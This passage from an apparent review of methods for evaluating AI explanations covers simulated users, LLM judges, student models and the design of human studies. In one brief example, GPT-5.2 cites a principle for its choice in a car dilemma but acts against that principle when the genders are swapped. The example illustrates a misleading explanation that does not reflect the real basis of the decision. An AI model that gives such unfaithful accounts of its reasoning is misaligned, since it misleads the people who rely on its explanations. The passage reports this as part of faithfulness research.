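Some designs give people evidence that is easier to check. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and others in which language-model explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. An inconsistency is a useful warning because people can notice it without knowing the subject. Similarly, in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations that were easy to check reduced over-reliance.

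The effect was larger when the explanation described an answer's weaknesses. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied systems that look up documents and write an answer from them. For each of 30 questions, they produced a better answer from relevant documents and a worse one, either from documents that covered only part of the topic or by having the language model answer without documents.

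Participants saw both answers and said which they trusted more, or that they trusted both equally. They then judged the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation. One listed the supporting passages, another linked each statement to its source, and the third indicated whether the answer covered several aspects of the topic. All the explanations were truthful, so a worse answer might come with a notice that it had "no traceable origin".

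People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched their preference from the worse answer to the better one. Links between statements and sources produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23, and information about coverage 19. This is direct evidence that explanations can make trust follow the quality of the answer.

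The experiment probably exaggerates how much explanations help. Everyone judged the answers without explanations first, and no group judged them twice without explanations, so some people may have changed their minds only because they looked again. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. "Better" also meant better sourced or more complete, which is not quite the same as correct, since an answer without sources could still be true.

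Even when the explanation almost named the better answer, people did not prefer that answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Their comments give some of the reasons. Several preferred an answer that was clearer or gave practical advice, and some saw no need for sources for a matter of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Others relied on what they already knew.

Łajewska and Balog could write truthful notices because they had made the worse answers themselves. A real system can easily record that it wrote an answer without consulting any documents. Detecting that an answer leaves out something important is much harder, and a notice that wrongly called such an answer thorough might make people trust the answer more.

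## Replacing people with simulated users

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to rank explanation methods reliably. A *simulated user* is a program that does a participant's task, so a researcher can repeat the test thousands of times. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 combinations of models, datasets and explanation methods for about $7. The low price is only useful if the program responds to explanations roughly as people do, and the evidence on that is mixed.

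### Training a student model

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, judge an explanation by how much it helps a second model learn to imitate the first. They call the model that needs explaining the *teacher* and the imitator the *student*. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the teacher on a set of inputs and records its outputs.
2. An explanation method produces an explanation of each output.
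3. One student learns from the inputs and outputs alone. A second, otherwise identical student also learns from the explanations.
4. Both students predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, without any explanations.

The value of the explanations is the second student's accuracy minus the first's. Neither student sees an explanation of a test case, so the explanations can't give away the answers.

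*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applies the method to language models that answer questions about a passage from Wikipedia. Both students have to write an answer and an explanation, but they learn by reducing different measures of error:

first student: answer error

second student: answer error + λ × explanation error

The number λ sets how much the explanation counts. Since both students produce the same kind of output, any difference between them comes from learning the explanations.

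A student model learns differently from a person. It can adjust millions of internal numbers over many examples, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants studied only 16 examples. An explanation with hundreds of entries might help the student model but be useless to a loan officer. The reverse can also happen, because an officer who reads "unstable income" already knows why a lender would care, and the student model may not.

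### Training an agent for one use

Users often want to do something other than predict a model's output. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) therefore train a program, called an agent, to answer the question the user would face.

Suppose developers need to know whether a lending model learned from faulty data. The researcher decides what a participant would see, such as an application, the model's output and a feature attribution. The researcher then trains many lending models, some of them on data with a planted fault, so the right answer is known for each. In place of the participant, the researcher trains an agent on examples of this information paired with the right answers, then tests it on models it has not seen. Repeating this with other kinds of explanation shows which kind lets the agent find the most faults.

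The agent's accuracy measures how much usable information the screen contains, much like the ideal reasoner's score in Hullman and colleagues' framework. If the agent scores low even after hundreds of examples, a person who sees ten probably can't find the fault either, unless that person has knowledge of lending that the agent lacks. A high score shows that the information is there, but a person might still overlook it. Chen and colleagues tested forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and debugging, and reported that the agents could identify which explanations helped people in each task.

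### Prompting a language model

Both of these approaches require training a new model for each explanation method. ConSim avoids this by putting everything a participant would see into a prompt for an existing language model. It tests concept-based explanations of text classifiers, such as a model that reads a short biography and predicts the person's occupation.

The simulator first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter most for each occupation. It then sees 20 biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each output. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new biographies without explanations. Its score is the share it predicts correctly. As in Hase and Bansal's procedure, the classifier is wrong on half the cases.

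A concept found inside a network has no name, so the simulator usually sees the five words that activate it most strongly. The test therefore evaluates both the choice of concepts and how the researcher presents them. Poché and colleagues point out that formal measures usually ignore presentation. One method, SVD, scored well on several formal measures, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier's outputs.

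Scores from different datasets are not comparable, because some classifiers are easier to predict than others. The team therefore counted each combination of settings as a vote and ranked the methods by how many others each one beat. Non-negative matrix factorisation came first overall.

### Scoring the description of a neuron

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used simulation to grade written descriptions of single neurons. One language model receives texts marked with the neuron's activation on each word and writes a short description. A second receives only the description and new texts, and predicts the activation on every word. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

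Given the text "the wolf stood in deep snow" and the description "words about winter weather", the simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 10 for the six words. If the real values are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9, the correlation is almost 1. If the real value for "wolf" is 8 instead of 0, the correlation falls to 0.65, because the description leaves out wolves.

Predicting a number for every word takes a lot of computing, so later tests, including the one by Tigges and colleagues, often require only predicting which texts activate the neuron.

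All of these scores depend on the simulator as well as the description. A good description will score low with a weak simulator, and a description that would baffle most people may score high with a strong one.

### Explanations that help other models

The best evidence that simulated users can learn from explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. In it, 18 language models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models, acting as simulated users, then predicted each model's answer to a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The similar questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two attributes, so the simulated users did not have to predict answers about implausible patients.

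Explanations raised the simulators' accuracy for all 18 models by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. The corresponding figure was about 5% for the 28 volunteers in Hong and Roth's study, who answered different questions.

As a control, the researchers also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements helped less, even when the other model was stronger. If explanations helped only by supplying facts about heart disease, a stronger model's explanation should have worked at least as well.

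About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five simulators made the wrong prediction. In one case, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle implied that it would continue.

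*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares different kinds of explanation. Three small language models each answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge model predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. For Llama 3, one of the three models, the table shows how many percentage points explanations added to the share of predictions that exactly matched its answers. The last column shows the results of the student-model test.

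| Explanation | GPT-5 mini as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +17.9 | +15.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +3.9 | −1.0 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Fluent rewording of the influential text | +1.7 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
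| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

Step-by-step reasoning did best in every column. In Hong and Roth's other study, the judges gained no more from reasoning written before the answer than from a justification written afterwards. The difference may be due to the judge's prompt, which contained both questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quoted the passage gave the judge text it needed for the second question, even if the explanation revealed nothing about the model.

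Several results indicate that most of the benefit to the judges came from information about the passage. Influential sentences helped the judges but not the student, which already had the passage. Random sentences also raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy, by about 4.5 points, although influential ones raised it much more. When the judge received a different model's reasoning, it kept between 79% and 98% of the gain.

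The 15.3-point gain in the student's accuracy from Llama's reasoning is harder to dismiss. But reasoning from Mistral, another of the three models, raised the student's accuracy by only 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 points gained from justifications written after the answer.

### Good scores without any explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the ConSim experiment with new classifiers, more datasets and four different simulators, and added feature attributions and rationales. The methods ranked in broadly the same order as before. The simulators still scored above 0.7 on several datasets when the prompt contained only the task and the class names.

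This is surprising, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test cases. Write *c* for the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator predicts, and *e* for the share of its errors:

score = 0.5 × *c* + 0.5 × *e*

A simulator that always gives the true answer has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, so it scores 0.5. To reach 0.7 with *c* = 1, it needs *e* = 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If it misses any of the correct outputs, it has to match more of the errors. With *c* = 0.9, *e* must be 0.5. A simulator that scores 0.7 has therefore predicted at least 40% of the mistakes of a classifier it had no information about.

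The most likely reason is that both models make the same mistakes. A surgeon's biography may read like a physician's, or the dataset may have the wrong label. The researchers also limited some tests to three classes that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon, so only two wrong answers were possible. Balancing right and wrong outputs stops someone from scoring well by knowing every true answer, but not by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

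A researcher can subtract this baseline, as Hase and Bansal recommend, but the remaining gains are small. With three of the four simulators, concept-based explanations usually added one to three points. Attributions reliably helped one simulator and rationales helped none. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, tended to do worse with explanations. Any two kinds of prompt led to the same prediction in 77% to 90% of cases, so explanations rarely changed the simulators' answers.

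Either the explanations contained little useful information, or the simulators did not use them. Poché and colleagues favour the second possibility. Their "shortcut hypothesis" is that the simulators mostly solve the original task themselves. The clearest evidence comes from film reviews, where the simulators usually gave the review's true sentiment and so matched the classifier only about half the time, even when they had seen examples of its mistakes. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered their scores.

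The simulators scored 0.712 with both of two methods on these occupations, but this is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have had good reason to ignore what both methods displayed. For dentists, one method displayed the words "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counted against the class. The other displayed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as one that counted in favour, which looks far more helpful. However, a language model already knows that dentists work on teeth. It needs to know which dentists the classifier mistakes for surgeons, and neither list includes that information.

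Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse by themselves. That fits the shortcut hypothesis, although Poché and colleagues accept that their results do not prove it.

### Hiding the names of the classes

To keep simulators from solving the task themselves, ConSim replaced "surgeon" and "dentist" in some prompts with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". A simulator that has only the task description then has to guess, while one that also has examples and explanations must learn from them what each label means.

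The replication shows that this creates a different shortcut. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation whose only concepts are the class names, so it links Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it lets the simulator translate the labels and go back to solving the task itself. With hidden names, the invented explanation scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method. With visible names, it made a difference of only 0.002.

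Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, because a concept such as "teeth" also gives away the label. An explanation could therefore score well just for containing words typical of the class. Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- include extra cases that the classifier gets wrong;
- include an explanation that only reveals the labels, and check that real methods beat it;
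- use several simulators, report the results for each, and give more weight to the more capable ones;
- repeat the test often enough for stable averages, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance;
- choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from general knowledge.

The simulators in the replication were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might follow the explanations more closely, but it might also be better at the original task and so need them even less.

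### Agreement with people

Poché and colleagues justified the original ConSim experiment partly by citing evidence that simulated users reach conclusions similar to those of human studies. That evidence came from one comparison with a single study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) made a broader comparison, using adaptations of five human studies and 14 models that can process both text and images.

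They expected the models to rank the explanations in the same order as people's results did, but not to match people's actual scores. They compared the two orders with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are the same and −1 when they are reversed. The table gives the average over the 14 models, with 95% intervals.

| What people did in the original study | Average correlation | Models with an interval entirely above zero |
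|---|---|---|
| Learned a rule about blood alcohol, then made predictions | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | 11 |
| Judged whether someone earned over $50,000, with or without AI help | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 8 |
| Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 13 |
| Edited training data to improve a medical model | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | 5 |
| Rated their willingness to follow advice after a loan refusal | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 14 |

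The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best at 0.88. Gemma 3 27B did worst at 0.31, and its interval included zero.

Kenny and colleagues explain why the order might survive when the scores are wrong. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with two explanations, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the model's errors in estimating them. The model is certain to put the explanations in the right order if:

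|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

In the blood-alcohol study, people were right 63.6% of the time after learning from counterfactuals and 59.0% of the time without explanations, a gap of 4.6 points. Suppose a model scores 17 points higher than people with counterfactuals and 20 points higher without explanations. Its scores are 80.6% and 79.0%, so the order is still right, because the 3-point difference between its errors is smaller than the gap. A third group, which learned from causal explanations, was right 61.4% of the time, only 2.4 points more than the group without explanations, so a 3-point difference in errors could reverse that order.

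The condition is correct, but nobody can check it without knowing how people score. The condition also implies that simulators are least reliable for comparing explanations of similar quality, which designers often need to do. Kenny and colleagues' data support this. Across 26 pairs of explanations, more models got the order right when the gap between people's scores was larger.

The correlations also look stronger than they are. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions. Half of the six possible orders correlate positively with the human order, so a model that ranked the conditions at random would get a positive correlation half the time. The intervals treat the human ranking as certain, although the scores in the blood-alcohol study were so close that a repeat could easily put them in a different order. In the income study, the comparison condition had no AI advice, so a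 model could match the human order by responding to the advice instead of the explanation.

The loan figures show how strongly each model's responses favored advice that required smaller changes, not how closely they matched people's responses. In the original study, people's willingness to act on the advice was only moderately related to the size of the changes, so a model with a correlation of 0.76 may be less like people than one with 0.5.

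Agreement was least reliable on the task of improving a medical model. The original participants were 70 healthcare professionals, and their results differed little between the three conditions. Each simulator had five attempts to choose better training data for a diabetes classifier. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had a correlation of −0.5. A language model reviewed 420 of the fourth attempts and found that 21% contradicted the numbers or rules in the prompt. Only 9.5% of the attempts improved on the best earlier result.

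The simulators also struggled with a second version of the income study, in which people matched biographies to professions. The simulators were already so accurate without advice that explanations could do little to help. Poché and colleagues found the same problem with biographies from the same source. Kenny and colleagues left the biography version out of their main results, which probably makes the average correlation look better.

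Collecting more answers from a simulator does not make them more like people's answers. With 100 responses per condition, the models reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orderings found in their own full results. Their rankings are therefore stable, but they can still differ from people's rankings.

### Ratings and accuracy

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 38 people and two language models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model, identify iris flowers from four measurements. Each flower came with a LIME explanation, similar examples or no explanation, and both the people and the models rated the explanations. Each model produced 38 sets of answers.

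Participants rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy each explanation was. People and models gave similar ratings only for how understandable an explanation was, and only when they were given an explanation. On the other four qualities, at least one of the models differed significantly from people for each kind of explanation. Even the similar ratings are weak evidence of agreement, since a study of this size could miss a real difference.

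Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models assess explanations effectively with ratings, because the models rated a missing explanation lower than a real one. This test is very easy, since the prompt told the models that an explanation might be missing, and any reader could see when it was.

People's accuracy at identifying the flowers differed significantly from both models' in all three conditions. Explanations changed people's accuracy but had no significant effect on GPT-4o's. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o would have concluded that the explanations made no difference.

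The 38 sets of answers from a model also vary too little to be comparable to answers from 38 people. In a standard test that divides the variation between conditions by the variation within them, people's ratings gave ratios of about 22 to 29. GPT-4o's gave ratios above 5,000 because its answers hardly varied within a condition. Such a sample cannot show that an explanation helps novices and confuses experts.

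Language models have come closer to people on narrower tasks, such as Paulo and Belrose's intruder test, but Hong and Roth's judges matched individual volunteers' predictions poorly.

### When to use a simulated user

Simulated users are most useful before a human study, when there are too many possible designs to test on people. A trained agent can show that an explanation contains too little information for the task. Simulated users can also expose flaws in the test, such as questions that are easy to answer without an explanation or explanations that give away the answer. Fixing these problems before recruiting participants saves money, even if the simulated users' ranking of the designs is wrong.

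If an explanation doesn't help a language model, that is weaker grounds for rejecting the explanation, because the model may have solved the task without it. A researcher should first check that the simulator does poorly without explanations and improves when given one known to be informative. Kenny and colleagues suggest using simulators to choose a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted explanations on a small number of people. If the best explanation for people differs from the best one for the simulator, the researcher has little reason to trust the simulator's results for explanations that people never saw.

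The audit experiment by Hullman and colleagues, which used a language model as the auditor, shows where a simulated user is enough. If the language model finds the planted bias, the explanations contain enough information to reveal it. Human auditors might still miss it, particularly if they have many models to check and little time.

A simulator cannot replace people when the result depends on how they behave. SHAP explanations slowed the fraud analysts down, and many of the people who judged meals seem to have ignored the lists of ingredients. A language model processes the whole prompt every time, whether or not a person would bother to read it. It can produce a trust rating, but it has no money or patients at risk. Before a bank gives loan officers a new explanation, it has to study the loan officers themselves to learn whether they will still read it after fifty applications and whether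 they will reject bad advice.

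## Choosing participants, controls and sample size

A bank that studies its own loan officers can still get the wrong answer if too few take part or the comparison is unfair. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, reviewed 607 papers that had tested explanations on people and found that most fell short on reproducibility, discussing their limitations, or comparing the explanation with a baseline or a placebo. Most also used participants and settings that had little in common with real users and real work.

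### Who takes part

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught two chess tactics to online workers who were supposed to know the rules already. Participants rated themselves as beginners, intermediates or experts, but these ratings had no detectable relation to how well they played. Researchers who need participants of a certain skill level should test for it rather than rely on self-ratings.

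The other experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used a task that hardly anyone knows. Participants picked the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Starting later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years, so the best age depends largely on how long the person will live. Almost no one claimed to be an expert, so differences in prior knowledge were unlikely to hide the effect of an explanation. However, the results may apply only to beginners.

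Many researchers do not check what their participants know. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and mid-2022. Of the 152 that were meant to test only laypeople, 107 contained no indication that the researchers had asked about technical background. Some of the participants in those studies may have been programmers who had seen heat maps before.

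Peters and Carman also found that 150 of the 220 papers (68%) generalised beyond the population studied. Their standard was strict, because a single sentence saying "users prefer" instead of "participants preferred" was enough for a paper to count. The figure therefore partly reflects how researchers write. It is still a warning to readers, since a study of American crowd workers provides little evidence about loan officers in Malta, however many crowd workers take part.

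### Whether culture changes what people want

A second review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), examined where participants came from in 206 papers from the same search. Almost half of the papers did not report this. Of the 107 that did, 87 had participants only from Western, industrialised countries. In 193 of the 206 papers, there was no sign that the researchers were aware that culture might affect the results.

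Their concern comes from several psychology studies in which people in countries such as the United States tended to explain behaviour by internal causes such as beliefs or character. People in countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social roles, norms or circumstances. For example, an American might say that a nurse helps a patient because she is kind, while someone in India might say that she does so because it is her job.

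Peters and Carman argue that most AI explanations are inward-looking and describe what the model "thinks" or which factors it used. They suggest alternatives that refer to the system's task or rules. For example, instead of a message that it "thinks your current level matches" an exercise, an exercise app could show one stating that the exercise had suited most users at that level. None of the 206 papers compared people's responses to the two kinds of explanation.

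The prediction is plausible but speculative. The psychological studies were about how people explain each other's behaviour. Someone who explains a nurse's behaviour by her job may still want to know which part of a loan application led to a refusal. Peters and Carman acknowledge that they have no data on how people from different cultures would respond, and that sorting cultures into two types risks stereotyping.

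The Worldwide Universities Network (2026) described plans for an online experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America, in which some participants will use a version of ChatGPT with added explanations. The experiment could show whether explanations affect trust differently across regions. Testing Peters and Carman's prediction would also require comparing the two kinds of explanation.

### Pay and exclusions

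Pay affects how hard participants try. In a pilot of the chess experiment, people earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without any mistakes, and many stopped being careful after their first mistake. Shymanski and colleagues changed the rule so that each mistake cost 20% of the bonus for that puzzle. In the pension experiment, each year of error cost 25%.

Screening people before random assignment narrows the group that the results describe, but it does not make the comparison unfair. Removing people or answers afterwards is riskier, because the explanation may have affected which ones remain. In the chess experiment, 97 people made 371 attempts at the test puzzles. The team dropped attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 attempts by 70 people.

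If an explanation had kept people from giving up, this analysis would not have counted that benefit. About 56% of attempts remained in every group, so the exclusions probably did not cause the difference between groups. But the results apply only to attempts that went reasonably well.

### What to compare the explanation with

The pension experiment shows how much the choice of control matters. Its 189 participants were split equally into three groups. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages to file after each one. One group saw nothing more. Another also saw a placebo explanation that repeated what they had just been shown, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits. The third saw a real explanation, such as that the person would live long and so should file later to get larger payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

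| Shown during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 2.87 |
| Placebo explanation | 3.05 |
| Real explanation | 2.52 |

People who saw real explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, by 0.53 years. They also did better than people who saw no explanation, by 0.35 years, though not significantly. About a third of the gap between the real and placebo groups arose because the placebo group did worse than people who saw no explanation. That may have been chance, but it shows why a placebo should not be the only control.

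Each control tests a different rival account of why an explanation seemed to help, or why it failed.

| What the control group sees | Rival account it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The model's advice alone | The advice caused the whole improvement |
| Advice with a placebo explanation | Any reason, or any extra text to read, would have worked as well |
| Advice with a confidence score | People only needed to know how sure the model was |
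| Advice with a human-written explanation | An automatic explanation failed because no explanation could help with this task |

A placebo group also has the same interruptions as the group with real explanations. In the chess experiment, most of the screen blurred briefly whenever an explanation appeared. People without explanations could move sooner, and the score rewarded speed. Comparing real explanations with no explanations therefore mixed the effect of their content with the effect of the delay.

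Placebo explanations are hard to design. Shymanski and colleagues used placebos that mostly restated facts participants already knew, and they consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline. False explanations could mislead people, which would make the real explanation look good by comparison. Random ones can also influence people. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, random highlights made people follow the model more.

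Confidence scores are a demanding control because they are easy to provide and can influence people on their own. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhang and others in which the trust of 72 people rose with the AI's confidence scores. If an explanation merely looks more convincing when the model's confidence is high, it may add no information beyond the score.

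A human-written explanation is most useful when an automatic one fails, because if the human version helps, the automatic method is probably at fault. If neither helps, people may not need an explanation or may not be reading it. The researchers wrote the real explanations in both the chess and the pension experiments, so their results show what a good explanation can do but don't measure how well any existing method works.

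For a designer deciding whether to add an explanation to a product, the most important control is the same product without the explanation but with any confidence score that users would see anyway. The other controls matter more for finding out why the explanation works.

### How many people a study needs

A study can miss a real effect or find one that does not exist. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and aim for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

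people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the standardised mean difference the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.5, this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group. Haag found that adding explanations to advice had an average benefit of 0.09, which would require about 1,940 people per group. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

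Two groups of 1,940 would cost about $19,000 at the $5 a person that Buçinca and colleagues paid for judging meals. Finding a difference of 0.09 might not be worth that much. The researcher should decide the smallest improvement that would be useful and calculate the sample size from that. A gain of one percentage point may matter to a bank that makes a million loan decisions a year but not to a small clinic.

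Peters and Carman accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including limited funds or the size of earlier studies, but still found that 194 of the 220 papers (88%) gave none. Papers that gave a reason tended to have larger samples.

The pension experiment had 63 people per group, the number that the formula gives for a difference of 0.5. Shymanski and colleagues do not report such a calculation, and say only that their sample was larger than those of similar studies. If the true difference between two groups of that size were 0.09, a study would detect it only about 8% of the time. The measured difference would have to be at least 0.35 to be significant, about four times the true value, which is why small studies that find significant effects tend to overestimate them.

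A small study that finds no difference is also weak evidence that none exists. To argue that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to name the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Shymanski and colleagues did this for placebo explanations and no explanations, and set the limit at half a year of error. But real explanations beat no explanation by only 0.35 years, so a difference as large as the benefit they hoped to find could still count as equivalent.

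### What repeated measures can save

Each participant can see one condition or several. If the same people work with and without the explanation, differences in skill matter less, and the total number of people needed is about:

people in total = 2 × (1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The symbol ρ stands for the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. It is high when people who do well in one also do well in the other. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5.

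| Difference to detect | Two separate groups, total | Same people in both conditions, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 126 | 32 |
| 0.2 | 785 | 196 |
| 0.09 | 3,880 | 970 |

Testing each participant in every condition greatly reduces the number of people needed, but people cannot forget an explanation they have seen. If it taught them something about the model, they will take that knowledge into the next condition. They may also improve with practice or get tired. Researchers can vary the order so that half of the participants start with each condition, but this works only if each condition affects the one after it by about the same amount. Separate groups are usually safer when an explanation teaches participants about the model.

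Repeated measures are most valuable when participants are scarce. The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues had eight professionals. Even with repeated measures, a study of that size could reliably detect only a difference of one standard deviation or more, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the repeated measurements.

### Counting people instead of answers

In the pension experiment, 189 people each made 18 choices in the test, 3,402 in total. Someone who misunderstands pensions will make the same mistake repeatedly, so their later answers add less information than a new person's would. Analysing the choices as if each came from a different person would therefore be wrong. Shymanski and colleagues avoided this by averaging each person's errors and comparing the 189 averages.

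If everyone gives *m* answers, and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person, the answers are worth only this many independent ones:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With 18 answers per person and a correlation of just 0.1 between answers from the same person, the 3,402 choices provide as much information as 1,260 independent ones. A test that treated all the choices as independent would find a significant difference between groups about 23% of the time when there was none, instead of 5%. At this correlation, one person's answers can never provide more information than ten independent answers, however many questions that person is asked.

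In their chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues analysed 208 test attempts by 70 people. They report that real explanations, which they call "actionable", led to significantly better scores than placebos, but they do not say whether they compared attempts or people. If they compared attempts, the evidence is weaker than their result suggests.

The cases that participants judge are a sample too. In the meal study by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI was wrong on only six plates. Recruiting another thousand people would have shown more precisely how people respond to those six mistakes, but not how they would respond to others.

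### Fixing the analysis in advance

In the pension experiment, Shymanski and colleagues scored the same test answers by years of error and by the bonus earned. The bonus was the same for every error of four years or more. The real explanation's advantage over no explanation was significant for the bonus (p = 0.036) but not for the error (p = 0.073). They reported both results, but a less careful team could have reported only the significant one.

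*Preregistration* prevents this. Before collecting data, researchers publish their main measure, sample size and rules for excluding people. Without it, a reader cannot tell how many analyses the team tried. If there is no real effect, a team that tests three unrelated measures has a 14% chance of getting at least one significant result.

Jason Collins, who works on using AI in financial decisions, has read hundreds of experiments on how people work with AI. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins (2025) reports that almost none of the experiments were preregistered and that fewer than 10% of the papers had openly available data. Collins emailed many researchers for their data and received the materials within a day for about 20% of the requests, but most got no reply. These are one reader's impressions, not a systematic count, but they agree with what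 Pičulin and colleagues found about reproducibility.

Other researchers cannot repeat an experiment without such materials, especially if it used custom software. Few studies are replicated, as Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University notes in a talk that Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar. According to *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024), researchers often reuse questionable study designs from earlier papers. Copying a design without checking it can repeat the same error in a series of studies, which then appear to confirm one another.

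### A checklist for reading a study

- Who took part, and did the researchers check what they already knew about the task and about AI?
- Did the pay reward careful work throughout?
- How many people did the researchers assign to each condition, how many were left in the analysis, and could the explanation have affected who dropped out?
- Did a control group see the same advice and confidence score without the explanation? If the study says why the explanation worked, did it include a placebo?
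- What is the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and would a smaller one still matter?
- Does the analysis count people, or does it treat every answer as a separate person?
- Did the researchers publish their main measure and exclusion rules before collecting data?
- If they report "no difference", how large a difference could they have missed?
- Do the conclusions go beyond the people and cases in the study?

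## Why the results do not reduce to one score

A bank choosing among ten explanation methods would like one number for each. In interviews reported in *ExCritique* (2026), all nine practitioners said that automated scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations. One pointed out that nobody has time to read every explanation in a large dataset. But the practitioners also stressed that there is no single definition of a good explanation, and one said that "the most important issue is making sense of the score". There are several arguments against relying on one number, some much better than others.

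### Understanding has to be inferred

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers infer it from what people predict, decide and say. Any of these can mislead, as when someone correctly predicts a lending model's output for the wrong reason.

Researchers cannot observe a person's understanding of a model, but that alone does not rule out a single score. Teachers cannot observe a pupil's understanding of arithmetic either, yet they add up exam marks because pupils who do well on some questions tend to do well on the others. If the signs that someone understands a model were correlated in the same way, researchers could average them.

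### The measures disagree

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) compares automatic scores with people's ratings. It uses HotpotQA, a public competition in which systems answer questions from parts of ten Wikipedia articles and explain each answer by picking out the sentences that support it. The competition ranks systems by *joint-F1*, which measures how closely the answers and sentences match the ones that human annotators chose.

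The team took ten real systems and made five artificial ones, such as one that gave correct answers with random sentences. Five crowd workers judged each system, for a total of 75 workers, and each worker rated 25 answers. Most correlations between automatic scores and the workers' ratings were below 0.5. The table shows where four systems ranked among 14 on three criteria. The second criterion, LocA, measures the extent to which the answer appears inside the explanation rather than outside it.

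| System | Joint-F1 | LocA | Usability ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT (real) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| S2G-large (real) | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| Annotators' answers and sentences | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Annotators' answers with every sentence | 11 | 2 | 8 |

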